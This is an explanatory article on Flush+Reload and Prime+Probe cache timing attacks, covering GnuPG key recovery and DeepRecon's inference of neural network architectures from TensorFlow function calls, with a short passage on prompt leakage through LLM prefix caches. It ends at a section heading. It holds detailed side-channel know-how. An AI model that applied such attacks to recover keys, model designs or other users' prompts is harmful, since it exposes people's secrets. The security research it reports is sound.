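# Flush+Reload cache attacks and what they reveal about deep learning computations

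## Processor caches, shared libraries and neural network software

Flush+Reload is a timing measurement that lets one program detect whether another program on the same machine has just run a particular piece of shared code. Researchers call the measuring program the attacker and the observed program the victim. Flush+Reload is a side-channel attack, which infers information from an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation and doesn't require a stolen password or a software bug. Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, introduced it as a way to recover encryption keys. Since 2018, security researchers have used it on deep learning software to find out which operations a neural network performs, in what order and for how long.

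Flush+Reload attacks can reveal deep learning computations because programs on a computer share hardware and library code, which saves money and memory. Deep learning software also runs different code for each kind of step in a network, so an attacker can tell the steps apart by seeing which code runs.

### Caches and cores

A processor core works much faster than main memory, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. This design is cheap and compact but slow to read, and the memory sits on separate chips some distance from the core. A cache is a small store on the processor itself that uses four to six transistors per bit and delivers its contents within a few cycles of the processor's clock. Because each bit needs so much circuitry, there is room for only a little cache. The hardware fills it with copies of whatever the core has used recently, since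 the core is likely to need the same material again soon. On an Intel server of the early 2010s, Yarom and Falkner timed reads at about 230 cycles from main memory and 33 to 43 from the nearest cache. Both figures include the overhead of the timing itself.

A cache line is the smallest block that a cache loads or discards, and it is 64 bytes long on common x86 processors. Caches hold instructions as well as data, and a line has room for perhaps fifteen instructions. When a core runs a function, it fetches the function's instructions into the cache, where they stay after the function finishes until other instructions or data replace them. Their presence in the cache therefore suggests that the function ran recently.

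A fast reload suggests that another program used a cache line but does not prove it, because processors also prefetch lines that they predict a program will need. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026) reports read times on four server processors. On the AMD and Intel chips, reads slowed in clear steps as the data outgrew each cache. On the two Nvidia chips, the steps were less distinct, probably because the hardware had recorded the sequence of addresses on an earlier pass and was fetching lines ahead of the program.

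Processors have several levels of cache. Each core has its own very small first level (L1), with separate parts for instructions and data, and a somewhat larger second level (L2). Several cores share the last-level cache, usually L3, which is the largest. The Nvidia, Intel and AMD servers in *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs* (2024) have this arrangement. In *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), Ehtesabi, Hossain and colleagues measured read times on a recent AMD server processor, the EPYC 9655. A read took about 4 cycles from the 48 KiB data part of L1, 7 to 18 from the 1 MiB L2, and 23 to 50 from the 32 MiB L3.

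The simplest way for one program to detect what another has loaded is through a cache they share. Programs on different cores can share only the last-level cache, and some processors have several of these. The EPYC 9655 has 96 cores on 12 dies, and the eight cores on each die share a 32 MiB L3, so two programs on the same processor may have no cache in common. By contrast, all 88 cores of Nvidia's Vera share a single 164 MiB L3. In the Intel processors that Yarom and Falkner studied, the last-level cache held a copy of everything in the smaller caches, so evicting a line from it also removed the line from every core's private caches.

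Two programs share even more hardware when they run on the same core. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, and both use its L1 and L2 caches. In Intel's version the threads also compete for the arithmetic units, whereas Vera gives each thread its own share of nearly everything except the caches. Some servers don't offer SMT. The AMD machine that Moore and colleagues used in Amazon's cloud exposed only one thread per core, and Ehtesabi and colleagues report that their computing centre switches SMT off because its typical workloads gain almost nothing from it.

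### One copy of a library for every program

The operating system gives each program its own range of virtual addresses and keeps a table that translates them, page by page, into physical addresses. A page is usually 4 KiB, or 64 cache lines. A program can reach only the physical pages listed in its own table, which keeps programs out of each other's data.

The tables also let programs share memory. A deep learning framework, the software library that carries out a network's operations, can take up hundreds of megabytes, so giving every running program a separate copy would waste memory. When a second program loads a library file that is already in memory, the operating system points the new program's table at the existing pages. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) note in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache* that Windows, macOS and Ubuntu all do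 this by default. They add that the popular frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch are open source, so an attacker can load and study the same code that the victim runs. The operating system identifies shared pages by their file on disk, so two users who have each installed a separate copy do not share pages this way, even if the copies are identical.

Page deduplication searches memory for pages with identical contents, whatever their origin, and merges them into one physical copy. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Samepage Merging*, developers built the Linux version to fit more virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) onto one host. It merges only private memory, not the pages of files. However, the host treats everything inside a virtual machine as the private memory of one process, including the library code its guest system has loaded.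 Merging requires a program to mark its memory as eligible and an administrator to switch the feature on. Whether a cloud operator does so affects how far Flush+Reload can reach from one customer's virtual machine into another's.

This sharing does not let one program tamper with another. Shared pages are either read-only or copy-on-write. When a program tries to write to a copy-on-write page, the operating system pauses it and makes it a private copy. The attacker cannot alter the victim's code or read the victim's inputs and results, which lie in pages that the attacker's page table does not list. But the two programs share the physical page of code, and therefore its lines in any cache they both use. When the victim runs a function, the function's lines enter that cache, and the attacker can detect them by evicting a line, waiting, and timing a new read.

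### A network as a sequence of operations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing arrays of numbers through a fixed series of operations called layers. The cache studies began with image-recognition networks, whose computation consists mostly of a few types of operation.

| Operation | What it computes | What the designer fixes | What training sets |
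|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Slides small filters over the input and, at each position, multiplies and sums the numbers underneath | Number and size of filters, step between positions, padding at the edges | The numbers in each filter |
| Fully connected layer | Makes each output a weighted sum of all inputs | Number of outputs | One number for each pair of input and output |
| Activation | Applies one simple function to every number; the common ReLU replaces negatives with zero | Choice of function | Usually nothing |
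| Pooling | Reduces each small region to its maximum or average | Size and spacing of regions | Nothing |
| Addition of a skip connection | Adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one | Which layers to join | Nothing |

A neural network's architecture is the designer's choice of layers, their sizes and their connections. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) calls these choices hyper-parameters, a word that other authors also use for the settings of the training procedure. The weights are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Inference is running the trained network on a new input.

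A network's weights take up far more space than a description of its architecture. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs can be described in one line, but it has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, not counting the constant that many designs add to each output. A convolution with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 3 colour channels, has 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 weights. Whole networks have millions of weights or more, while a page or two of text can describe the architecture.

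### From model definition to machine code

A small image classifier in PyTorch might have a convolution, a ReLU, a pooling step and a fully connected layer, defined in a few lines of Python that name the layers and their sizes. Each layer calls an operator, a named operation that PyTorch implements in compiled code, and this code does almost all of the arithmetic. PyTorch has more than 3,500 operators, counting variants.

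One operator can have several implementations, such as one for ordinary processors and one for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and a component called the dispatcher chooses between them. A PyTorch developer, ezyang (2020), describes it as a table of function pointers for each operator, with entries for different kinds of hardware and for tasks that cut across them. When the classifier reaches its convolution, the dispatcher checks the arrays passed to the operator and some state of the current thread, then calls the matching compiled function, or kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). According to PyTorch's *Registering a Dispatched Operator in C++*, the dispatcher first calls a kernel for automatic differentiation, the bookkeeping that training requires. A second dispatch then calls the kernel that computes the result.

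On an ordinary processor, that kernel may well pass its heaviest computation to a specialised library such as OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL. A common implementation of convolution copies each patch of the image into a column of a large matrix, writes the filters as the rows of another, and multiplies the two using the library's general matrix multiplication (GEMM) routine. The fully connected layer also uses this routine, but ReLU and pooling do not, because they are not matrix multiplications.

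A single inference by the classifier executes functions in this order: convolution kernel, GEMM, ReLU kernel, pooling kernel, fully connected kernel, GEMM. Each function occupies its own cache lines, and each layer needs the previous layer's output, so the order of execution follows the order of the layers. Hong and colleagues found the same correspondence in TensorFlow, where the functions they monitored ran once for every instance of a layer type. They attribute this to how widely used frameworks divide their internals into stacked parts. The monitored functions lie below the interface that users see and above the hardware-specific code, so Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker can watch them even when a GPU does the arithmetic, whereas watching GEMM in the processor's cache requires a victim that multiplies its matrices on the processor.

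The weights leave far fewer traces. Multiplying by 0.3 takes the same instructions as multiplying by 0.7, so a trained network runs essentially the same code as an untrained one of the same shape. The exceptions arise when software runs different code for different numbers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of side channels by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), cites a timing attack on software that skips multiplications by zero. The time saved depends on the data, and the attackers used it to predict how the network had classified its input.

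### Why anyone would hide an architecture

A neural network's architecture largely determines how accurate and how fast the network can be. Finding a good one costs money, because designers usually train many candidates on the same data and compare them. Yan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that training and checking each candidate takes hours to days. A competitor who learns the chosen architecture can skip this search. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models on the scale of GPT-4, but that money pays for the weights, which someone who steals only the architecture does not get.

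Attackers also want a model's architecture because it makes further attacks on the model easier. Yan and colleagues list three kinds of attack from the literature of the time and state that all of them require knowing the architecture. In model extraction, the attacker queries a network and trains a copy with the same architecture on the answers. In membership inference, the attacker trains several networks of that architecture on known data, learns how their outputs differ between examples that were in their training data and examples that were not, and uses this to infer whether a given record was in the victim's training data. The third kind of attack recovers details of the training procedure. All three matter most when the weights or the training data are confidential.

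Knowing a network's architecture helps attackers create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the network misjudges them, but it is not strictly required because attackers can also guess at a similar network. Hong and colleagues give the case of a malware scanner built on a neural network. Testing one crafted file after another against the scanner risks discovery, but an attacker who has learned the architecture by silent observation can train a stand-in on public data and test the files on that instead. How well the results carry over depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the original.

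Many architectures are already public. The early cache attacks were tested on VGG and ResNet, two families of image networks from published papers. If a company uses a public design, the leak reveals which one it chose and possibly which public network it started from. The first motive for an attack, avoiding the search for an architecture, matters only when the design is original.

### Language models have caches of another kind

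Servers that run large language models also keep caches that leak information through timing, but these are separate from the processor caches that Flush+Reload measures. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes arrays called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The serving software stores these arrays in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Many services also keep a prefix cache, so when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored arrays for that text.

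Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, explain how prefix caching can leak other users' prompts. The server returns the first token of a reply sooner when the opening of the request is already in the prefix cache. A customer can therefore submit guesses, time the responses, and piece together how someone else's prompt began. In their measurements, the time difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and almost disappeared when the server was busy. Unlike Flush+Reload, this attack requires no program on the victim's machine and no shared page of code, only permission to send requests to a server that shares its prefix cache between users. It reveals the wording of a prompt, but not the order in which library functions ran.

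## The Flush+Reload measurement, 2013–2014

### One round

An attacker using Flush+Reload repeats three steps on a single cache line of shared code. It first uses a processor instruction to evict the line from every cache, including the private caches of other cores. It then waits for a fixed interval while the victim runs. Finally, it reads the line and times the read. If the victim used the line during the wait, the processor has already put a copy back in the shared cache and the read is fast, which researchers call a hit. Otherwise, the line comes from main memory and the read is slow.

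x86 processors let any program use this instruction, even on pages that the program may only read. Yarom and Falkner adapted the idea from a 2011 attack by Gullasch, Bangerter and Krenn, who ran the attacker on the victim's own core and kept interrupting the victim to take measurements. Yarom and Falkner saw that the instruction also clears the last-level cache, so an attacker can measure from a different core while the victim runs undisturbed. The two programs may have the shared code at different virtual addresses, but this makes no difference, because the last-level cache identifies lines by physical address.

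The attacker compares each read time with a threshold to decide whether the data came from the cache or from main memory. Yarom and Falkner chose their threshold by timing 100,000 reads from the L1 cache and 100,000 from main memory on an HP desktop with a four-core Intel processor. Nearly every L1 read took 44 cycles, including the overhead of the timing. Over 98% of the memory reads took 270 to 290 cycles, most of the others took around 880, and none took less than 200. When the attacker and victim run on different cores, the victim's copy comes from L3 instead of L1, which adds 22 to 39 cycles according to Intel's documentation. A hit should therefore take about 66 to 83 cycles. Yarom and Falkner set the threshold at 120 cycles, between the slowest expected hit and the fastest read from memory.

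These times vary between machines, so an attacker has to calibrate the threshold for each one. Inside a virtual machine on a Dell server, about 0.02% of memory reads took over 6,000 cycles, which Yarom and Falkner attributed to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Such delays slow the attack but don't cause false hits, because a very slow read is still above the threshold. The gap between cache hits and memory reads also remains wide on newer hardware. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Novel and Existing Cache Side Channels* (2025), Rauscher, Fiedler and colleagues tested two recent Intel server processors. Slow hits (the 95th percentile) were 170 cycles faster than fast memory reads (the 5th percentile) on one processor and 124 cycles faster on the other.

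### Reading a key from GnuPG

Yarom and Falkner demonstrated the measurement on GnuPG, a free encryption program, while it signed messages with RSA. To sign a message, the program raises a number b to a secret exponent e and keeps the remainder after division by a public number m. GnuPG 1.4.13 did this with a method called square-and-multiply, which goes through the bits of e from left to right. The result x starts at 1. For every bit, the program replaces x with x² mod m. If the bit is 1, it then replaces x with x·b mod m.

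The exponent 5 is 101 in binary. The first bit turns 1 into b, the second squares b to give b², and the third squares that to give b⁴ and multiplies by b to give b⁵. GnuPG had separate functions for squaring, multiplying and taking the remainder, so a 1 bit ran the sequence square, remainder, multiply, remainder, and a 0 bit ran only square, remainder. Someone who knows the order in which the functions ran can therefore work out the bits 101 without seeing any of the numbers in the calculation.

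The attacker monitored one cache line in each of the three functions, in intervals of 2,500 cycles. The secret calculation for one signature with a 2,048-bit key lasted 15,690 intervals, or about 18 milliseconds. In the trace excerpt in the paper, a 0 bit takes four or five intervals and a 1 bit takes nine or ten. About a hundred intervals give the thirteen bits 0110011010011.

GnuPG speeds up signing by splitting the secret exponent into two parts, in this case 1,022 and 1,023 bits long, and running square-and-multiply on each. Either part is enough to break the key. Yarom and Falkner recorded 1,000 signatures in each of four settings. In two, attacker and victim were ordinary programs under one operating system, and the attacker shared the victim's code by loading the same program file. In the other two, the programs ran in separate virtual machines, and the hypervisor's page deduplication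 merged their copies of the file.

| Machine | Setting | Average wrong bits per signature | Most wrong bits in one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP desktop | Same operating system | 1.41 | 15 |
| HP desktop | Separate virtual machines | 26.55 | 196 |
| Dell server | Same operating system | 25.12 | 96 |
| Dell server | Separate virtual machines | 66.12 | 190 |

The paper reports that the attack recovers an average of 96.7% of the key bits from a single signature or decryption between virtual machines, and 98.7% within one operating system. As shares of the 2,045 bits in the two exponents, both percentages match the results from the Dell server, where the attack worked less well than on the HP desktop. On the desktop, the error rate within one operating system was below 0.1%. The 96.7% figure appears in the revised paper that Yarom and Falkner presented at USENIX Security in August 2014.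 The abstract of the July 2013 preprint gave over 98%.

If even a few per cent of the bits are wrong, a key is hard to complete by guessing, partly because the attacker may not know where the errors are. If the attacker misses about ten intervals in a row, the gap could hide one 1 bit or two 0 bits, so the position of every later bit becomes uncertain. A second signature largely solves this, because the interruptions that cause errors seldom fall in the same place twice. Yarom and Falkner merged several random pairs of recordings from the Dell server's virtual machines by hand and found at most one wrong bit in each result. They concluded that two signatures are enough to recover the key.

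The test conditions were favourable because the attacker and victim were the only load on the machines, and on the two-processor Dell the researchers ran both programs on the same processor. They expected other programs to add noise but did not measure how much. GnuPG's developers responded with version 1.4.14, which multiplies for every bit and discards the result when the bit is 0, so the sequence of functions no longer depends on the key.

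### What a trace contains

The attack produces a trace, which lists the monitored lines that gave a hit in each interval. The attacker learns from it which pieces of code ran, roughly when, and in what order. The trace does not record order within an interval, so if the squaring and remainder lines both give a hit in the same one, it does not show which function ran first.

A trace does not include the numbers the victim passed to a function or got back from it. The GnuPG attack did not need them because the secret determined which function ran next. If a program runs the same functions in the same order regardless of the secret, a trace of those functions contains no information about the secret.

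A trace also does not identify the caller. Every program that uses a shared page brings the same physical line into the cache, and the attacker's read is equally fast whichever program loaded it. If several copies of GnuPG sign at the same time, their squarings and multiplications mix in one trace. Yarom and Falkner state that an attacker could recover nothing from the mixed trace. In their tests only one copy ran at a time, so they knew which copy's calls they were recording.

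A trace can differ from what the victim did. Suppose an attacker monitors one cache line in each of three functions a neural network uses, for convolution, activation and pooling. The attacker reads all three lines at the end of each interval and evicts them again.

| Interval | What the victim does | Convolution | Activation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits for an input | – | – | – |
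| 2 | Starts a convolution | hit | – | – |
| 3 | Continues the convolution | hit | – | – |
| 4 | Continues the convolution | hit | – | – |
| 5 | Finishes the convolution | hit | – | – |
| 6 | Runs two short activations | – | hit | – |
| 7 | Runs one pooling step | – | – | hit |
| 8 | Copies data with unmonitored code | – | – | – |
| 9 | Runs one short activation during the attacker's read | – | – | – |
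| 10 | Runs one pooling step | – | – | hit |

The single convolution call produces four hits because its monitored line lies inside a loop, so the victim fetches the line again each time the attacker evicts it. Four short convolutions, one per interval, would leave the same trace. In interval 6, two activation calls produce only one hit. The first call brings the monitored line into the cache, the second finds it already there, and the attacker reads the line only once, at the end of the interval.

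The attacker records no hit for the activation in interval 9. The attacker has already begun reading the line from main memory when the victim requests it, so the read takes its full time and counts as a miss. The victim then uses the copy fetched by the attacker's read, and the attacker evicts that copy, which removes the evidence of the victim's access. If the victim had requested the line slightly earlier, its request would have shortened the attacker's read, and the measured time could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

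The victim made six calls during this trace, but an attacker who counts each unbroken run of hits as one call would find four: a convolution, an activation and two pooling steps.

### How long to wait

A longer interval makes a call less likely to coincide with the attacker's read, but it also combines more calls into one observation. If Yarom and Falkner had used 25,000-cycle intervals on GnuPG, each interval would have covered one or two bits of the key. Most would have shown hits on all three lines, and the attacker would have lost the order of the function calls, which reveals the key.

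Short intervals have a drawback too, because reading and evicting take up a larger share of each one. Rauscher and colleagues call the part of a round in which an attacker misses the victim's activity the blind spot. On one of their processors, a full round with no pause took 614 cycles and missed 89.9% of single accesses by the victim, which puts the blind spot at about 550 cycles. As they lengthened the pause between rounds, the share of missed accesses fell towards zero. If the blind spot stays at 550 cycles, a pause of 5,000 cycles would reduce that share to about 10%.

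The number of monitored lines also limits how short an interval can be. On the Dell server, Yarom and Falkner needed about 2,200 of the 2,500 cycles in each interval to check three lines. They could still follow GnuPG because each operation lasted more than one interval and they had picked lines that the victim runs repeatedly during an operation. If the victim's use of such a line coincides with one read, the victim will probably use the line again before the next read. Shorter RSA keys were harder to attack because their operations are shorter.

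An attacker can also slow the victim down instead of measuring faster. Allan, Brumley and colleagues (2016), in *Amplifying Side Channels Through Performance Degradation*, repeatedly evicted shared code that the victim was using heavily, forcing the victim to fetch it from main memory each time. This made the basic operations of a signature algorithm in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 40 times slower. The attacker could then trace steps that had been too brief to catch reliably, and needed only six signatures to recover a key of the type Bitcoin uses.

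The attacker also misses whole intervals when the operating system pauses the attacker's program to run something else. The attacker can detect these gaps because the processor's cycle counter jumps ahead. In the printed GnuPG trace, two intervals are missing, but the intervals on either side still show that the victim was processing a 1 bit.

Missed calls matter less when calls are far apart. In a test in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), an attacker caught 97.66% of simulated calls spaced 10 to 30 milliseconds apart.

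### Hits without a call

A fast read shows that a particular line was in the cache, but not that the victim ran the code in it. Yarom and Falkner's traces contain hits on code that the victim had not reached, because processors load lines for reasons other than running them. They write in their introduction that the technique "does not suffer from false positives", which is fair only as a claim about which lines were in the cache.

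One reason is speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch before the deciding value is available, it predicts the outcome and starts work on the predicted path. In GnuPG, the branch depended on the current key bit. When that bit was 1, the next step was a multiplication, but the processor sometimes predicted a 0 and began to fetch the squaring code for the next bit. The attacker still recorded this as a hit on the squaring line. Monitoring lines nearer the end of each function removed these hits on the HP desktop but not on the Dell server.

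Prefetching has a similar effect. Allan and colleagues describe a prefetcher in Intel processors that groups neighbouring lines into pairs and, when a program needs one line of a pair, tries to fetch the other. A victim that runs only the code next to a monitored line can therefore cause a hit on it. *Flush+Flush* (2015) points out that the attacker's own reads can also trigger prefetching, so reading one monitored line may bring in another before the attacker has checked it. The Flush+Flush technique avoids this by never reading the line. Instead, it times the eviction instruction, which takes a slightly different time when the line is in the cache. Rauscher and colleagues found no measurable blind spot for it, though the timing difference was only about half as large as for Flush+Reload on one processor and less than a third as large on the other.

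A genuine hit can also be misleading. The attacker monitors a 64-byte line of code, which may include the end of one function and the beginning of the next. A line from the middle of a long function avoids that overlap, but a hit on it still doesn't prove that the function ran to the end.

An attacker who knows which sequences of operations a program can produce can rule out some false hits. In GnuPG, a remainder step always follows a squaring, so an isolated hit on the squaring line during another operation probably comes from speculative execution.

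### Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload works only if attacker and victim share a page, which led researchers to look for an attack without that condition. Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, pointed out that no cloud provider was then known to share memory between virtual machines. They showed that an older technique, Prime+Probe, could extract keys through the last-level cache.

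Prime+Probe relies on the fact that a cache consists of many small groups of lines, called sets, and that each memory address can go into only one of them. The attacker fills a set with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that something else has used the set and pushed out some of the attacker's data. This is the reverse of Flush+Reload, where a fast read indicates activity by the victim.

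A Prime+Probe attacker learns that a cache set was used but not which address was responsible. The HP desktop's last-level cache has 8,192 sets of 12 lines each. With 8 GiB of memory, about 16,000 lines compete for each set, and any program that uses one of them can disturb the measurement. *Leaking Control Flow Information via the Hardware Prefetcher* (2021) gives this as the reason that Prime+Probe is more general than Flush+Reload but less resistant to noise.

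Liu and colleagues attacked the same version of GnuPG on the same model of HP desktop, and also on a Dell server. The victim decrypted files with ElGamal, another encryption method that used square-and-multiply. The researchers monitored only the cache set that held the squaring code and inferred each bit from the time until the next squaring. That time was about six intervals after a 0 bit and 16 or 17 after a 1 bit.

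Liu and colleagues' attack took more work than Flush+Reload at almost every stage. To check one cache set, they had to read 12 lines on the desktop and 20 on the server. They used intervals of 5,000 cycles, twice as long as in the Flush+Reload experiment. A Flush+Reload attacker can find the right line by studying the program file, but Liu and colleagues had to search for a set with the rhythm of repeated squaring, which took about 120 runs of the victim on the desktop and 240 on the server. They then discarded recordings in which the exponent came out far too long or too short, 46 of 817 on the desktop and 297 of 959 on the server. The remaining recordings still contained errors.

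Prime+Probe works without shared pages, and its rounds can be shorter than those of Flush+Reload when the attacker targets the small L1 cache, which requires sharing a core with the victim. Rauscher and colleagues measured 281 cycles per round on one processor, with a blind spot of about 24% when there was no pause. Evict+Reload combines the two techniques and needs a shared page but not the flush instruction. The attacker pushes the shared line out by filling its cache set with other data, then times a read of the line as in Flush+Reload. Allan and colleagues report that eviction takes 325 cycles, compared with 41 for the flush instruction, and warn that it sometimes fails, which leaves the line in the cache and produces a false hit.

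Both techniques that evict by filling a set are harder to use between cores on recent Intel servers. Liu and colleagues relied on the older Intel design, in which evicting a line from the last-level cache also cleared it from the private caches. The server processors that Rauscher and colleagues tested no longer do this, so the victim can keep running code from its private caches, where an attacker on another core cannot evict it. Prime+Probe therefore detects only the activity that reaches the shared cache. Flush+Reload still works between cores on these processors because its flush instruction also removes the line from the private caches.

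## Counting layers from framework function calls, 2018

In 2018, Hong and colleagues used Flush+Reload on TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework. While a network runs, their attack, DeepRecon, records which layer functions the framework calls, how many times, and in what order. The counts were accurate enough to tell well-known image networks apart. They don't include layer sizes, though, and the attacker had to know the network's design family to work out its complete architecture from them.

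### Access to the machine but not to the model

DeepRecon's attacker is a program without administrator rights that runs on the same operating system as the victim. Both programs load the same copy of TensorFlow, so they share its pages of code. The attacker waits for the victim to run the network, and never sends the network an input or sees an output.

Hong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get such a program onto the machine by logging in to a computer that several people use, or by hiding the program in something the victim installs, such as a browser extension. The browser route looks harder, because browsers don't normally let an extension's code use the processor's flush instruction. The experiment starts with both programs already running on one computer with an Intel laptop processor and a 4 MB last-level cache.

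Earlier methods inferred a network's architecture from its outputs in response to queries. Hong and colleagues cite one by Oh and colleagues, also from 2018, which trained many candidate networks, discarded the poor ones, and then trained another model to recognise a network's design from its outputs. The candidate stage took 40 days of GPU time for 10,000 variants of LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. DeepRecon needs no candidates and sends no queries that the victim might notice. Hong and colleagues also claim better accuracy, but DeepRecon requires a program running on the victim's machine, while the earlier attack requires only permission to query the network.

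### Ten functions

The attacker prepares by reading TensorFlow's source code to find the function that carries out each type of layer. Hong and colleagues chose ten functions in version 1.9. Eight correspond to features of the architecture, which they call attributes: convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs, max pooling, average pooling, softmax (which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities), merges (which join two branches, as at the end of a skip connection) and biases (which add a constant to each of a layer's outputs).

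Each layer produces one call, so the attacker counts layers by counting calls, but must also know where one inference ends and the next begins. Two inferences of VGG19, which has 16 convolutions, produce 32 convolution calls, the same number as one inference of a network with 32 convolutions. DeepRecon therefore monitors a ninth function, which TensorFlow runs once per query, and splits the trace at each hit on that function.

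The tenth function runs only during training, when TensorFlow works out how to adjust a layer's bias. Developers often take a network someone else has trained, freeze most of its layers, and retrain the last few for a new task. An attacker who watches the retraining can count the layers that change and subtract that number from the known total to find how many are frozen.

### Accuracy on thirteen networks

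Hong and colleagues tested DeepRecon on 13 convolutional networks: two VGGs, three ResNets, three DenseNets, two MobileNets, InceptionV3, InceptionResNet and Xception. For each network they picked ten single queries and averaged the counts. The main part of the paper has the results for VGG19 and ResNet50.

| Attribute | VGG19, true | VGG19, observed | ResNet50, true | ResNet50, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
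| Convolution | 16 | 16.2 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 18 | 18 | 49 | 48.9 |
| Max pooling | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Merge | 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Bias | 19 | 18.7 | 50 | 49.8 |

In Hong and colleagues' table, the total error, which is the sum of the differences between the observed and true counts, is 1.1 out of 62 for VGG19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet50. (ResNet50's true counts add up to 172.) In the paper's text, the errors are 2.6 and 3.1. Hong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but they may have calculated the larger figures query by query. If the true count is 16 convolutions and two queries give 17 and 15, each query has an error of 1, but their average has none. With either pair of figures, the error is less than 5% of the calls.

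The victim's slowness also helped the attacker. Hong and colleagues report that one ResNet50 inference averaged 17.88 seconds on the test machine, so the monitored calls came about a tenth of a second apart on average. By comparison, GnuPG's squarings and multiplications had lasted a few microseconds each.

The paper's appendix reports much less accurate results for some of the other networks. Each cell below gives the true count, then the average observed in single queries.

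| Network | Convolutions | ReLUs | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 13 / 13.0 | 15 / 15.0 | 0 / 0 |
| DenseNet201 | 200 / 203.1 | 201 / 199.6 | 98 / 99.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 94 / 86.9 | 76 / 62.9 | 15 / 14.7 |
| InceptionResNet | 244 / 234.0 | 203 / 186.4 | 83 / 84.2 |
| ResNet101 | 101 / 106.9 | 97 / 96.9 | 32 / 98.7 |
| ResNet152 | 155 / 164.3 | 150 / 150.7 | 50 / 151.7 |

For the two larger ResNets, the attacker counted three times as many merges as the networks contain. Hong and colleagues got the same averages, 98.7 and 151.7, when they repeated the measurement over ten consecutive queries, so chance is an unlikely cause. The function they monitored for merges is part of TensorFlow's common code for element-by-element arithmetic, so other steps in these networks may run it too. The count for the first MobileNet also suggests this, because the attacker recorded an average of 28.3 merges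 even though that design has no skip connections.

An error this consistent does little to hinder an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can run ResNet101 on their own computer, see about 99 apparent merges, and look for that number in the victim's trace. The error matters more with an unfamiliar network, because the attacker has no reference copy to run and would mistake the false merges for real ones.

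### Rebuilding ResNet50

Hong and colleagues used the order of the calls to work out how the layers fit together, since the counts alone don't show this. They also relied on their knowledge that image networks usually consist of repeated blocks of layers followed by one or more fully connected layers.

VGG16 is the simpler of Hong and colleagues' two examples. Each of its blocks ends with a pooling layer, so the five pooling calls divide the trace into five blocks. These contain 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 convolutions, and three fully connected layers follow. The recorded sequence had no errors, but Hong and colleagues could narrow the network down only to "configuration 'C' or 'D'", two versions of VGG16 in the original VGG paper. These have the same layers in the same order but differ in the size of some filters, which DeepRecon does not measure.

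ResNet50 begins with a convolution and a max-pooling layer, continues with 16 blocks in four stages, and ends with average pooling and one fully connected layer. Each block ends in a merge, which adds the block's input, carried by a skip connection, to its output. Most are identity blocks, with three convolutions. The first block of each stage is a residual block, which has a fourth convolution on the skip connection to resize the input to match the output.

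To reconstruct the network, the attacker divides the trace into blocks, counts the convolutions in each block to identify its type, and then counts the fully connected layers at the end. Hong and colleagues describe using pooling layers as the block boundaries, as in VGG16. But ResNet50 has two pooling layers, which can mark only the beginning and end of the series of blocks, so the merges must separate the 16 blocks. Four convolutions before a merge indicate a residual block and the start of a new stage, and three indicate an identity block. Counted this way, the stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, which matches ResNet50's published design.

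The true counts fit this structure. Four residual blocks with four convolutions each, twelve identity blocks with three each, and the opening convolution make 16 + 36 + 1 = 53 convolutions.

Hong and colleagues print one recorded sequence next to the correct one and mark errors in six of the 16 blocks. In two identity blocks, the attacker missed a convolution and recorded only two before the merge. Neither block type has two, so the attacker can't identify these blocks by counting alone. The attacker can correct the count only by knowing that ResNets contain no such block.

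The other four marked blocks are the residual blocks, and all four differ from the correct sequence in the same way.

| | Order of calls in a residual block |
|---|---|
| Correct sequence in the paper | convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, convolution, convolution, merge, ReLU |
| Recorded sequence | convolution, convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, convolution, merge, ReLU |

These may not be measurement errors. The skip connection's convolution has no ReLU after it and needs only the block's input, so TensorFlow can run it before the other three. If it did, the attacker recorded the calls in their true order, and the supposed correct sequence reflects only the order in which the paper lists the two branches.

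Reconstructing the branches also depends on knowing that the network is a ResNet. A hit on the merge function shows that the network joined two results, but not which two. In ResNet50, the attacker already knows that every merge joins a block's input to its output. A network with the same sequence of layers but different connections could produce the same trace. In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (2020), Hong, Davinroy and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 attack requires the attacker to know the family and so "cannot steal novel architectures". In *DeepCache* (2024), which presents a different cache attack, Liu, Yuan and colleagues likewise conclude that DeepRecon narrows the range of possible designs without recovering the connections between layers.

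### Recognising a network from a list

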